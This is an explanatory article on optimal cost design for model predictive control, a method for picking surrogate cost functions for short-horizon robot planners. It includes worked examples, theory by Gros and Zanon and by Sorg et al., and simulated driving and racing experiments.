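# Optimal cost design for model predictive control: choosing a cost function for a short-horizon planner

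## Why can a planner do worse when it is given the true cost?

Optimal cost design for model predictive control is a robotics method for choosing the cost function that a short-horizon planner minimises. Avik Jain, Lawrence Chan, Daniel Brown and Anca Dragan introduced it in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (2021), a paper for the conference Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC). A cost function scores a robot's behaviour, and lower scores are better. For a self-driving car, it might add up penalties for driving slowly, getting too close to other cars and straddling a lane line. Engineers usually give the planner the same cost function that describes the task. Jain and colleagues argue that this can be a mistake, because a planner that takes computational shortcuts may do the task better when it minimises a different cost.

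In model predictive control (MPC), a robot measures its state, computes the best sequence of controls for the next few steps, carries out only the first control, and then repeats the process. Replanning this way lets every new measurement correct the course. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, the method developed in chemical plants in the 1970s, partly because chemical processes change slowly enough that the computers of that decade could finish an optimisation in time. Robots now run the same loop tens or hundreds of times a second.

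### The plan and the rollout

The task horizon T is the number of steps over which the designer judges performance on the task. The planning horizon K is the number of steps each plan covers. K is usually much smaller than T because longer plans take longer to compute.

Write $x_t$ for the state at step t, $u_t$ for the control and $C(x_t, u_t)$ for the true cost of that step, meaning the cost by which the designer really judges the task. At each step the planner solves

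$$\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+K-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} C(\hat x_{t+k}, u_{t+k}), \qquad \hat x_t = x_t, \quad \hat x_{t+k+1} = \hat f(\hat x_{t+k}, u_{t+k}).$$

The hats mark predictions, and $\hat f$ is the dynamics model, the planner's rule for how the world responds to a control. The solution, K controls and the states that should follow from them, is the plan. The rollout is what the robot actually does over all T steps of planning and replanning, and the score of the task is the true cost of the rollout:

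$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C(x_t, u_t).$$

In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) writes that the later controls in a plan "remain predictions". The next plan generally replaces them with different ones, so a rollout consists of the first steps of T different plans and need not resemble any of them. The planner minimises the first sum T times, once for each plan, but does not minimise the second.

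The paper's central point follows from that gap. If we replace C with a surrogate cost C' in the first sum but keep C in the second, each choice of C' produces a rollout with some true cost. There is no general reason why choosing C' = C should give the lowest true cost.

No surrogate can beat the true cost if every plan covers all the remaining steps, the solver always finds the best plan, the model is exact and nothing unexpected happens. The tail of an optimal sequence is itself optimal for the problem that remains (Richard Bellman's principle of optimality), so each new plan would match the rest of the old one, and the rollout would match the first plan. A surrogate can therefore help only when at least one of these conditions fails. Jain and colleagues blame four departures from this ideal: a short horizon, local optimisation, plans that ignore future replanning, and an approximate dynamics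 model.

### Four shortcuts

A planner with a horizon of K steps counts the penalties within those steps but ignores later costs and benefits, so it can choose an action that has a low cost within the horizon but leads to a bad state. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car that heads for an obstacle at speed and brakes too late because its horizon is too short. Replanning does not solve this problem. In a similar example, Lee calculates that a cart moving at 1 metre per second, with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the obstacle first enters the plan when 0.15 metres remain, no later plan can stop the cart in time.

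The usual remedy is a terminal cost, an extra term on the last state of the plan that estimates all later costs. Lee gives a small example. A system drifts away from its target according to $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$ with a greater than 1, and each step costs $\tfrac12 q x_t^2 + \tfrac12 r u_t^2$, which penalises distance from the target and control effort. A planner with a horizon of one step counts only the current state, which the control cannot change, so any effort just adds to the cost. The best plan is therefore to do nothing at every step, and the system keeps moving away from its target. Adding a terminal cost of $\tfrac12 s x_{t+1}^2$ changes the best control to $-\tfrac{as}{r+s}x_t$, and the system settles whenever s exceeds r(a − 1). The planner then does far better on the original cost, even though it is minimising a different one. With a = 2, q = r = 1 and a starting state of 1,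 the original cost over five steps is about 2.2 when s = 3, compared with 170.5 without the terminal cost.

For linear systems with quadratic costs and no constraints, engineers can compute the exact terminal cost, and MPC then reproduces the infinite-horizon optimum at any planning horizon. In other cases, finding the exact terminal cost is as hard as solving the whole remaining task, and Lee warns that an arbitrary weight is no substitute for it. Even so, Gammelli and colleagues write that MPC often comes very close to the infinite-horizon optimum if the designer carefully tunes the horizon, the terminal cost and the constraints. But a designer who tunes a terminal cost is no longer giving the planner only the true cost. Jain and colleagues also let the designer change the rest of the cost function, including to correct faults unrelated to the horizon.

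Local optimisation is one such fault. Most robot planning problems are nonconvex, so the cost, as a function of the plan, has several local minima. Passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right are separate minima, and a solver can't get from one to the other by small improvements because the paths in between hit the obstacle. Fast solvers work by small improvements, so one that starts with a path on the left finds the best path on the left, even if that path is poor. Solvers commonly start from the previous plan, shifted by one step, which saves time but can keep the robot near the same minimum from one replan to the next. A designer can try more starting guesses, which takes more computing time, or use a surrogate cost that leads the solver from its usual starting guess to the better minimum.

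Ordinary MPC also plans as though it will never plan again. The plan is one fixed sequence of controls, and under uncertainty that sequence has to serve for every way the world might turn out. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb and may or may not step out. A single sequence that is tolerable in both cases brakes now. Someone who expects to look again in half a second can keep rolling and brake only if the pedestrian moves. In symbols, let θ stand for the unknown fact and L(u, θ) for the total cost of a sequence u. If the robot will learn θ after one step, then

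$$\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(u,\theta)\big] \;\ge\; \min_{u_0}\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\min_{u_1,u_2,\dots} L(u_0,u_1,u_2,\dots,\theta)\Big].$$

The planner computes the left side. A robot that chose its later controls after learning θ could achieve the right side, which is never higher. The difference is the value of waiting for information, which the planner leaves out. Because some first controls preserve more options than others, the planner can rank them in the wrong order.

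Other researchers try to fix this fault with a richer planner. *CoPlanner* (2025) contrasts the classical driving objective, which gives the car one plan, with a contingency policy, under which the car starts with the same short plan for every plausible future and branches afterwards. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that such planners search a tree of scenarios and constrain the decisions to be identical across branches until the uncertainty resolves. The designer has to specify when that will be. If the branching time is too early, the car risks committing to the wrong branch. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) addresses this risk by postponing the decision for as long as every branch stays within reach. Trees also grow quickly, so some designs stop branching after a few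 stages. The surrogate-cost approach keeps the simple planner and looks for a cost under which its fixed sequences happen to keep options open. Jain and colleagues report a simulated car that delays a decision in this way.

The last shortcut is the dynamics model. A planner that must replan many times a second needs a model that is quick to evaluate, and quick models are approximate. The plan is then optimal for $\hat f$, while the robot moves under the true dynamics. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) formally analyses whether a controller that is optimal for the model still stabilises the real system, and how much the mismatch adds to the cost. Replanning helps because each plan starts from a fresh measurement, but it does not correct the model. In Lee's examples, a steady load repeatedly pushes the robot off course, and an error in the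 estimated speed makes the controller underestimate its stopping distance. Such errors do most harm when the plan runs close to a limit, as low-cost plans often do. For example, the shortest path round an obstacle leaves the smallest margin. A surrogate cost that penalises closeness more heavily restores some of that margin.

McKinnon and Schoellig had already used the cost to compensate for a bad model in *Context-aware Cost Shaping to Reduce the Impact of Model Error*. They consider a robot that repeatedly follows a path along which its model is only sometimes accurate, and they correct the predicted cost to discourage actions whose true cost is higher than the model predicts. Their correction is meant to make the cost prediction accurate, whereas a surrogate in the sense of Jain and colleagues doesn't have to be accurate about anything. All four faults affect the rollout through the first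 control of each plan, and a surrogate succeeds if it makes those first controls good. One adjustment can therefore offset several unrelated faults, but it may not suit another planner, because those faults depend on the particular horizon, solver and model.

### A slow car, worked through

In an invented example, a car comes up behind a slower one. Each step spent following costs 1. Changing lanes takes two steps that cost 3 each, and after that the road is clear and each step costs 0. The task lasts T = 15 steps, and each plan covers K = 5 steps. The model is exact, the solver always finds the best plan and nothing is uncertain, so only the short horizon can make the planner do worse.

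Over five steps, staying in the lane costs 5, changing lanes at once costs 3 + 3 = 6, and changing later costs at least 7. The lowest-cost plan is to stay, so the car stays for one step and plans again. The comparison is the same at every replan, so the car stays for all fifteen steps. Each plan is optimal over its five steps, but the total cost is 15, whereas changing lanes at the start would have cost 6.

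If the planner's weight on slowness is raised from 1 to 1.5 and the cost of a lane change stays the same, the planner predicts a cost of 7.5 for staying and 6 for changing, so the car pulls out. One step later, the planner predicts a cost of 3 for finishing the manoeuvre and 7.5 for dropping back behind the slow car, so the car finishes. Its true cost, which still weights slowness at 1, is 6. Any planner weight above 1.2 would have had the same effect.

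A longer horizon or a terminal cost would also have worked. Over seven steps, staying costs 7 under the true cost, so the planner would not choose it. If a plan ends behind the slow car with ten steps left, the remaining cost is at least 6, and adding that 6 as a terminal cost raises the cost of staying to 11. The heavier weight on slowness acts as a crude terminal cost spread over the plan's five steps. It adds only 2.5, but that happens to be enough.

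The surrogate can also overstate the cost of staying in the lane. Suppose the slow car takes an exit after five steps. Staying then has a total true cost of 5, compared with 6 for changing lanes, so a planner with the true cost stays. The planner with the surrogate still assigns staying a cost of 7.5, so it changes lanes and incurs a true cost of 6.

| Cost given to the planner | Planned cost of staying | Planned cost of changing | What the car does | True cost if the slow car remains | True cost if it leaves after 5 steps |
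|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost (slowness weighs 1) | 5 | 6 | Stays | 15 | 5 |
| Surrogate (slowness weighs 1.5) | 7.5 | 6 | Changes lanes | 6 | 6 |

In the second situation, the five-step plan already covered everything that mattered, so the surrogate had no error to correct. Which cost is better overall depends on the traffic. If a share p of slow cars leaves after five steps and the others remain, the true cost leads to an average of 15 − 10p and the surrogate to 6, so the surrogate does better when p is below 0.9. If a designer chose the weight on roads where slow cars seldom turn off, the car would drive slightly worse than with the true cost on a road where 95% of them do.

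## How does the method find a better cost, and must one exist?

Jain and colleagues find the surrogate by trial and error. They propose a cost, let the planner drive with it, and score the drive under the true cost. Every candidate is a weighted sum of the same features, such as the gap between the car's speed and its target speed, closeness to another car, and distance from the centre of the lane. In this section, θ is the vector of weights in the true cost and θ' is the vector of weights given to the planner, so C is $C_\theta$ and C' is $C_{\theta'}$. In the pedestrian example, θ stood for an unknown fact instead.

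### A search wrapped around a planner

The inner problem is ordinary MPC under the candidate weights. At each state $x_t$ the planner solves

$$\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+K-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} C_{\theta'}(\hat x_{t+i}, u_{t+i})\Big],$$

where the expectation averages over whatever the robot is unsure of, such as which lane another driver will choose. Call the first control of the solution $u_t^{\text{MPC}}(\theta')$. The robot applies it, updates its estimate of the other driver and plans again. The outer problem is to choose the weights whose rollouts have the lowest expected true cost:

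$$\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C_{\theta}\big(x_t, u_t^{\text{MPC}}(\theta')\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and the expectation also covers the other driver's behaviour. The planner uses only the candidate weights θ', and its behaviour is then scored with the true weights θ. Jain and colleagues call this problem optimal cost design for MPC (OCD-MPC).

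For the outer search they use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a standard optimiser that works by sampling. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw several weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution centred on the current best guess.
2. For each vector, run the planner for T steps from each of n starting states.
3. Add up the true cost of each rollout and average over the n rollouts.
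4. Rank the vectors by that average, move the centre of the Gaussian towards the best ones, and reshape its spread so that later samples favour the directions that worked.

The search starts with a standard deviation of 0.05 and stops after 85 candidates. Jain and colleagues scale every weight vector to length 1, which doesn't change how the weights rank plans. They write that they keep the weights with the "highest fitness", but their formula for fitness is the average true cost, so the best candidate is the one with the lowest value.

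CMA-ES uses no derivatives, which helps in the slow-car example. The true cost there drops from 15 to 6 when the weight on slowness passes 1.2 and is flat on either side, so its slope gives no direction for the search. A sampling method can find the lower cost once a single candidate lands past the jump. If the search starts from the true weights (1 for slowness and 3 for each step of a lane change), scaled to length 1, and samples with a standard deviation of 0.05, about one candidate in eight makes the car change lanes. Even where the true cost varies smoothly, computing its derivative would require differentiating through T successive planning problems, each solved with 100 steps of gradient descent.

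Derivatives can still work for some planners. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how the first control of a plan changes with the cost parameters and use that gradient to tune the parameters. Their formula requires the solution of the planning problem to satisfy certain regularity conditions. It also describes only small changes, so it would not reveal a better plan on the other side of a jump.

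### What the search requires

The designer needs a true cost that gives a number for any rollout, and somewhere to run the rollouts, either the real world or a simulator that resembles it where it matters. In one test by Jain and colleagues, wind blew across the road. The planner's model left out the wind, but the rollouts used to score each candidate included it. If they had scored candidates with the planner's own model, the search could not have corrected for the wind, because no rollout would have shown its effect. Similarly, a surrogate tuned against simulated drivers suits real drivers only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

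The third requirement is computing time. With 15 steps and a single starting state, 85 candidates need 1,275 plans. In the standard setting, the solver tries three starting guesses per plan and takes 100 gradient steps from each, for a total of 382,500 gradient steps. Ten starting states would need ten times as many. However, the candidates in a round can run in parallel, and all this work happens before the robot is used. Afterwards, each plan takes about as long to compute as under the true cost.

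In *PRISM*, Dan, Hurova and colleagues (2026) tune the cost weights of a planner for two-armed robots that carry trays, hand over cubes and lift boxes. They score each set of weights over full episodes with randomised starting conditions, and the tuning raised success rates on all four tasks. They say the approach needs a reasonably accurate physics model and that a person must still design the structure of the cost.

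When trials run on real hardware, a bad candidate can cause damage before it is scored. The method in *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) therefore tries only weights that, with high probability, keep performance above a required level. It builds up this safe set as trial results come in. Jain and colleagues did not need this restriction because the crashes in their trials were simulated.

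### Fewer trials, more weights, several tasks

Jain and colleagues mention Bayesian optimisation as one alternative to CMA-ES. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results of all the trials so far. For untried weights, the model gives a predicted cost μ and an uncertainty s. A common rule is to try next the weights with the lowest μ − βs, where a larger β gives more preference to uncertain weights. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, report that Bayesian optimisation generally needs fewer trials than CMA-ES and similar methods but more computation between trials. It therefore suits problems where each trial is slow or expensive. They reviewed 110 studies on physical hardware, the vast majority of which tuned fewer than ten parameters.

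Two simulation studies from 2025 go beyond a handful of weights and a single task. The first, *High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning* (Hirt, Suwanto and colleagues, 2025), adds a small neural network to the planner's cost and tunes all of its parameters. The test system is a cart that has to balance a hinged pole. The planner looks 10 steps ahead, and the score covers 80 steps. With 66 parameters, every version of Bayesian optimisation clearly beat random guessing. With 546, the usual Gaussian process was only marginally better than random, and with 1,116 it was no better. A Gaussian process whose measure of similarity between parameter vectors is derived from an infinitely wide neural network still lowered the cost with 1,116 parameters. All the methods did worse as the number of parameters grew, and the evidence comes from one linearised system, so the study shows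 that a search of this size is possible but not that it is reliable.

When a new task has a different true cost, the search normally has to start again. In *A Hierarchical Surrogate Model for Efficient Multi-Task Parameter Learning in Closed-Loop Control*, Hirt, Theiner and colleagues (2025) avoid some of this repetition by learning how the robot moves under given weights instead of learning the final score. Their model predicts the next state and control from the current state and the planner's weights, so they can calculate the score of a predicted rollout under any true cost. Each 25-step trial also supplies 25 pieces of data instead of one. They tuned five weights for a cart-pole on two tasks with different true costs, repeating the experiment 30 times. On the first task, their method started level with ordinary Bayesian optimisation and ended slightly ahead. On the second, it improved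 faster because it could reuse what it had learned on the first.

The reuse has limits. Both tasks had the same dynamics and planner, and a planner with a different horizon would move the robot differently under the same weights. The method also works best if behaviour changes continuously with the state and the weights, which the researchers warn is not always true of nonlinear MPC. The sudden switch to overtaking in the slow-car example is a simple case of discontinuous behaviour.

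### Does a better cost have to exist?

A better search is of no use if there is nothing to find. Jain and colleagues argue that, in theory, some surrogate always leads MPC to the best possible trajectory. Let $u_t^*$ be the controls of that trajectory and take

$$C'(x_t, u_t) = \lVert u_t - u_t^* \rVert^2.$$

This cost is zero when the planner chooses exactly the optimal controls and positive otherwise. It is also bowl-shaped in the controls, so a local solver can't get stuck in a false minimum. The argument is correct, but anyone who can write down this cost has already solved the T-step problem and could send the controls directly to the robot. The list $u_t^*$ also fits only one starting state and one course of events. If the wind pushes the car off the trajectory, the cost still rewards the old controls, and fixing this would require knowing the optimal control for every state the car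 might reach. Jain and colleagues call the cost impractical and ask whether a more ordinary family of costs can help.

When the cost is a weighted sum of features, the true weights are themselves a candidate, so the best weights can't do worse than the true cost on the distribution of situations that the search uses. They may not do better, though. In the slow-car example, suppose that 95% of slow cars turn off after five steps, signalling beforehand, while the rest stay on the road. The planner's cost has only two features, slowness and lane changing, and they don't distinguish the two kinds of slow car over the first five steps. Any choice of weights therefore makes the robot either overtake both or follow both. Following both costs 5.5 on average and overtaking both costs 6, so the true weights are already the best available. A robot that took the turn signal into account would average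 5.05, but no reweighting can achieve this because the cost lacks a feature that distinguishes the two cases.

### A cost that makes up for a wrong model

Gros and Zanon prove a more informative existence result, which gives a formula for the replacement cost. Let $V^*(x)$ be the lowest expected true cost from state x onwards, with each later step discounted by a factor γ of at most 1. Let $Q^*(x,u)$ be the same quantity when the robot first applies control u and acts optimally afterwards:

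$$Q^*(x,u) = C(x,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(x^+)\big],$$

where $x^+$ is the true next state. The planner's model predicts a possibly different next state, $\hat x^+$. Gros and Zanon give the planner the step cost

$$\hat C(x,u) = Q^*(x,u) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\hat x^+)\big]$$

and the terminal cost $V^*$. According to their Theorem 1, the planner then chooses the optimal control for the real system, whatever its horizon and even though its model is wrong.

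The proof is a short cancellation. Add up the discounted step costs along a predicted trajectory $\hat x_0, \hat x_1, \dots, \hat x_K$ that starts at the real state x, and include the terminal cost. Each $-\gamma^{k+1}V^*(\hat x_{k+1})$ from one step pairs with the $Q^*$ term of the next, and the terminal cost cancels the last one. What remains is the expected value of

$$Q^*(x,u_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \gamma^k \big[Q^*(\hat x_k,u_k) - V^*(\hat x_k)\big].$$

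No bracket can be negative, because $V^*$ is the lowest value of $Q^*$ at that state, and each bracket is zero when the control is optimal. The optimal controls therefore minimise every term at once, including the first, which determines what the robot does.

The theorem assumes that $V^*$ has a finite expected value along the trajectories that the model predicts under the optimal policy. If the model predicts that optimal driving ends in a forbidden state with infinite cost, the cancellation fails. The theorem also assumes that the planner finds the true minimum. It covers planners with a short horizon and a wrong model, even those that compute one fixed sequence of actions for a random system, but it doesn't cover a solver that stops at a local minimum. Gros and Zanon warn that the new step cost can be very intricate, which could make the problem harder for a local solver.

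Substituting the definition of $Q^*$ shows what the new cost does:

$$\hat C(x,u) = C(x,u) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(x^+)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\hat x^+)\big]\Big).$$

The correction is the model's error about the next state, measured in future cost. Suppose the model predicts that a car steering straight will stay in mid-lane, where the future cost is 2, but the wind pushes it to the edge, where the future cost is 5. The correction then adds 3γ to the cost of steering straight.

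Lee's drifting system ($x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$, again with q = r = 1) shows how far ordinary weights can go towards this. With no discounting, the best control is about −1.62x, and the total cost from a starting state of 1 is 2.12. Suppose the planner instead has a horizon of one step and a model with 1.5 in place of 2. If it uses the original step cost and $V^*$ as the terminal cost, it chooses −1.21x, and the total rises to 3.24. Gros and Zanon's formula adds about $3.71x^2 + 2.12xu$ to the step cost and restores the optimum exactly.

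No reweighting of $x^2$ and $u^2$ can produce the product term $xu$. With positive weights on these terms, the planner never pushes harder than $-1.5x$ at any horizon, because in its model that already brings the state to zero. The total therefore stays above 2.17, so in this example these simple costs can't reach the optimum, though they get within about 2% of it.

Like the distance cost, the formula requires knowing the answer in advance, since anyone who knows $Q^*$ can pick the best control without planning. Gros and Zanon say that parameters matching the ideal cost exactly do "not exist in most non-trivial practical cases". In practice, they propose choosing a limited family of costs and adjusting the parameters with reinforcement learning, using data from the real system. This is similar to what Jain and colleagues do with CMA-ES, and it also gives up the guarantee of optimality.

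*Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (2022) extends the theorem by proving that suitable step and terminal costs exist even when the task discounts future costs and the planner does not. *Data-Driven Predictive Control and MPC* (2024) instead studies which models would let the planner keep the original step cost, with $V^*$ as the terminal cost. By the formula above, a model suffices if its error in future cost is the same for every state and control, since adding a constant changes no decision. A model could meet this condition while predicting the next state badly, and fitting a model to predict the average next state does not guarantee that it meets the condition. *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition.

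### Would a terminal cost be enough?

If the model is exact, the correction disappears and Gros and Zanon's step cost is the original C. Only the terminal cost $V^*$ needs to be added, which raises the question of why anyone should change the rest of the cost.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) answered this question in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* for planners that search a tree of possible futures. They use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, and their "leaf-evaluation heuristic" is a terminal cost. They show that if a planner computes every expectation exactly and its only flaw is a short horizon, using $V^*$ to evaluate the end of the plan corrects the flaw completely, so no redesigned reward can do better.

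They also prove that a redesigned step cost can do anything a terminal cost can. Take any terminal cost Φ and spread it over the plan by using the step cost

$$C_\Phi(x,u,x') = C(x,u,x') + \gamma\Phi(x') - \Phi(x),$$

where x' is the next state. When we add up the discounted steps, each Φ in the middle of the plan appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^k C(x_k,u_k,x_{k+1}) + \gamma^K\Phi(x_K) - \Phi(x_0).$$

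This is the original cost plus the terminal cost, minus a number that depends only on the starting state. Every plan considered at a given moment has the same starting state, so their ranking is the same as with the terminal cost.

The converse fails, as two short paths show. Both start in state 1, end in state 3 and use the same two controls, but one goes through state 2 and the other through state 4. Suppose both have an original cost of zero. Any terminal cost is the same for both because they end in the same state, but a general step cost can be higher for the path through state 4. This matters when a planner misjudges something in the middle of a path that the final state doesn't reflect, such as the risk of driving close to a kerb.

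Sorg and colleagues tested the difference in Marble Maze, a set of 5-by-5 grids with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earns 1, and falling into a pit sends the agent back to the start. In one experiment, each move had a 20% chance of slipping sideways, and the planner estimated each action's consequences from only two sampled outcomes. Rewards that the agent could adjust for every transition outperformed learned terminal values at each planning depth and came close to optimal behaviour. With $V^*$ itself as the terminal value, looking three steps ahead gave worse results than looking one step ahead, because a deeper tree accumulates more sampling error before reaching the terminal value.

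Another experiment removed the slipping and used UCT, a planner that builds its tree from simulated runs (100 per decision here). Its early runs include poor moves, which distort its estimates all along the path. Learned general rewards again came close to optimal behaviour at every depth tested, while learned terminal values did worse at a depth of 15 than at a depth of 5. At a depth of 5, terminal values tuned for the planner's actual performance beat $V^*$, so the theoretically correct terminal cost is not always the best one for a planner with flaws besides a short horizon.

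Those rewards had a separate adjustable entry for every transition in a grid of 25 cells. A driving cost with a few feature weights has far less freedom and can't reproduce every terminal cost. The proof that general step costs include all terminal costs therefore doesn't apply to the family that Jain and colleagues search, and experiments are needed to tell whether reweighting or a terminal cost helps a given car more.

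## What did the experiments show, and how far do the results carry?

Jain and colleagues tested the method in a simulator where a robot car shares the road with a simulated human driver. Each plan covers K = 5 steps of a task that lasts T = 15 or 20 steps, which is a third or a quarter of the task. They compared CMA-ES with random search as a baseline. Only the cost weights change, so any difference between two rollouts in the same situation comes from them.

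### Overtaking, merging and waiting

In the overtaking scenario, the robot starts in the centre lane behind a car that holds a fixed speed below the robot's target speed. Changing lanes lowers the true cost over the whole task, but over a five-step horizon the penalties for being on or near the lane line outweigh the gain in speed. When the robot plans with the true cost, it therefore slows down and stays in its lane, like the car in the invented example. Planning with the surrogate makes it change lanes, which reduces the true cost of the rollout by 86%.

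The merging scenario tests the effect of local optimisation. The robot starts to the left of the other car and has to slow down and pull into the right lane. The solver gets one starting guess per plan instead of the standard three, so it is more likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum. This happens when it optimises the true cost, and the robot neither slows down nor merges. When it optimises the surrogate, still with one starting guess, the robot merges and the true cost falls by 24%.

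In the waiting scenario, the robot is on the line between two lanes and approaches a slow car that is also on the line. The other driver will soon move into one lane, and the robot's model gives each lane a probability of one half, so any fixed plan may choose the same lane as the other car. When the robot plans with the true cost, it slows down to avoid a collision and picks a lane arbitrarily to get off the line. When it plans with the surrogate cost, it keeps its speed until the other driver commits, then takes the free lane, which lowers the true cost by 49%. The planner is the same in both cases, so the delay in choosing a lane comes entirely from the surrogate's weights.

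An invented example shows how weights can have this effect. Suppose braking costs 4, holding speed between the lanes costs 1, and coming up fast behind the other car costs 10. A fixed plan to hold speed and then take the left lane has an expected cost of 1 + 10/2 = 6, so the planner brakes. A robot that held its speed and replanned would see which lane was free and incur a cost of only 1. Halving the weight on closeness lowers the expected cost of the fixed plan to 3.5, so the planner no longer brakes. Once the other driver has chosen a lane, the smaller penalty is still enough to send the robot into the free one.

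This approach depends on the other driver choosing in time. If that happens with probability q, and the robot otherwise has to guess, holding speed has an expected true cost of 1 + 5(1 − q), which is lower than the cost of braking only when q is above 0.4. A search that included only prompt drivers would not penalize weights that work badly with slow ones.

The percentages are a poor guide to which fault matters most, because they depend on where zero is set on the cost scale. In the slow-car example, the surrogate lowers the true cost from 15 to 6, a fall of 60%. Adding 1 to the cost of every step would change no decisions, but the fall would then be from 30 to 21, or 30%. The changes in behaviour are easier to interpret, because the robot overtakes, merges or waits where it previously did not.

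### Other starting positions and a crosswind

Jain and colleagues used one starting state per scenario for both the search and the final measurement, with error bars from seven trials. A tuned cost should look good in this test, since a thorough search will find weights that do at least as well as the true ones from that state.

The more demanding test used 24 starting states that the search had not seen, with ten repetitions. In two of the three scenarios, a surrogate tuned on a single starting state also worked on the unseen ones. In the third, the search needed about five or more starting states, which took at least five times as much computation.

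However, the unseen starts came from familiar scenarios, and each scenario had its own surrogate, so no single set of weights had to handle overtaking, merging and waiting. A car on an ordinary road would need either one set that works tolerably in all three or a reliable rule for switching between sets. Both are harder than the problem in the experiments, since a weight on speed that gets the car out from behind a slow vehicle could make it merge too aggressively elsewhere.

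The preprint of *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* also reports the crosswind test, in which a small random force missing from the planner's model pushes the car sideways. The abstract of the proceedings version mentions only the other three faults. Jain and colleagues repeated the search with wind in all three scenarios, and each time they found a surrogate that performed about as well as the still-air surrogate had without wind.

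The search ran in the wind, so the result gives little evidence about wind that the designer didn't anticipate. The planner also still had its short horizon, local solver and fixed plans, so much of the gain over the true cost may come from correcting those faults again rather than from correcting for wind. To separate the two effects, one would have to test the still-air surrogate in the wind and compare it with the surrogate tuned in the wind.

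### The comparison with a terminal cost

A terminal cost should help most in the overtaking scenario, because the main fault there is the short horizon. Jain and colleagues learned a terminal cost and added it to the true cost, which reduced the rollout's cost by 60%. Adding the same terminal cost to the surrogate instead gave an 80% reduction, also relative to the original rollout.

But the surrogate alone had already brought it down to 14. These figures support the claim that reweighting can achieve more than this terminal cost did, but they don't support combining the two. The combination did slightly worse than the surrogate alone, though the six-point gap may be noise.

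The experiments also don't show that terminal costs are inferior in general. Sorg and colleagues proved that an exact terminal cost fully corrects for a short horizon if the planner has no other flaw. A rollout cost of 40 when 14 was achievable means that the learned terminal cost was inexact, the local solver failed to use it, or both. A better terminal cost might have closed the gap.

Jain and colleagues also did not compare their results with a planner that has a longer horizon, which is the obvious remedy in the overtaking scenario, or with one that models what it will observe later, which is the obvious remedy in the waiting scenario. Both remedies take more computing time per plan. The experiments show that a surrogate helps a planner that uses little computing time, but not how close it brings that planner to one that uses more. They also involve no real vehicles and little variety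 in traffic.

### How many extra steps is a learned cost worth?

Research on car racing offers a partial answer. In *ZipMPC*, Rickenbach, Lahoud and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to set the cost weights of a short-horizon planner. At every replan, the network takes the car's speed, its position and heading relative to the track, and the curvature of the track ahead, and outputs corrections to a hand-designed cost. Training makes the first few steps of the short plan match those of a long-horizon planner that uses the hand-designed cost. Jain and colleagues instead score the rollout directly.

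With a simple model of the car, a five-step planner using the hand-designed cost took about 9.1 seconds per lap. The learned cost cut this to 8.39 seconds. To match that time with the hand-designed cost, a planner needed between 15 and 20 steps, which is more than ten extra steps. The learned cost added about 1 ms to the 60 ms that a five-step plan took, while a 25-step plan took 287 ms.

The task was harder with a second model, which includes the forces on the tyres. With a horizon of 12 steps, the learned cost cut the lap time from 20.36 to 12.82 seconds. The planner needed a horizon of between 18 and 25 steps to match that time with the hand-designed cost. With six steps, it never finished a lap using the hand-designed cost but finished at least 80% of its attempts using the learned one.

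Rickenbach and colleagues also ran the learned costs on two tracks that were not in the network's training data. The table's last column gives the share of the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon planners that the learned cost closed.

| Car model and track | Short horizon, hand-designed cost (s) | Short horizon, learned cost (s) | Long horizon, hand-designed cost (s) | Share of gap closed |
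|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, training track | 9.09 | 8.39 | 8.29 | 87% |
| Simple model, new track 1 | 6.89 | 6.31 | 6.27 | 94% |
| Simple model, new track 2 | 9.54 | 8.82 | 8.79 | 96% |
| Tyre model, training track | 20.36 | 12.82 | 9.89 | 72% |
| Tyre model, new track 1 | 15.12 | 12.00 | 8.72 | 49% |
| Tyre model, new track 2 | 17.74 | 15.12 | 10.25 | 35% |

With the simple model, the learned cost worked as well on the new tracks as on the training track. With the tyre model, it still helped on the new tracks but closed much less of the gap than it had on the training track. Neither new track had sharper bends than the training track, so the experiments did not test extreme conditions.

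Rickenbach and colleagues also tested a baseline closer to the surrogates of Jain and colleagues. It used a single correction to the weights, chosen by Bayesian optimisation and held constant around the track. With five steps and a 25-step teacher, this reduced the lap time only to 8.96 seconds, about a fifth of the way to the teacher's time. With ten steps, laps were slightly slower than with the hand-designed cost (8.61 seconds against 8.56). Weights that respond to the road ahead seem to matter a great deal here. However, the constant correction was tuned to imitate the teacher's plans, and a search that scored lap times directly might have found better constant weights.

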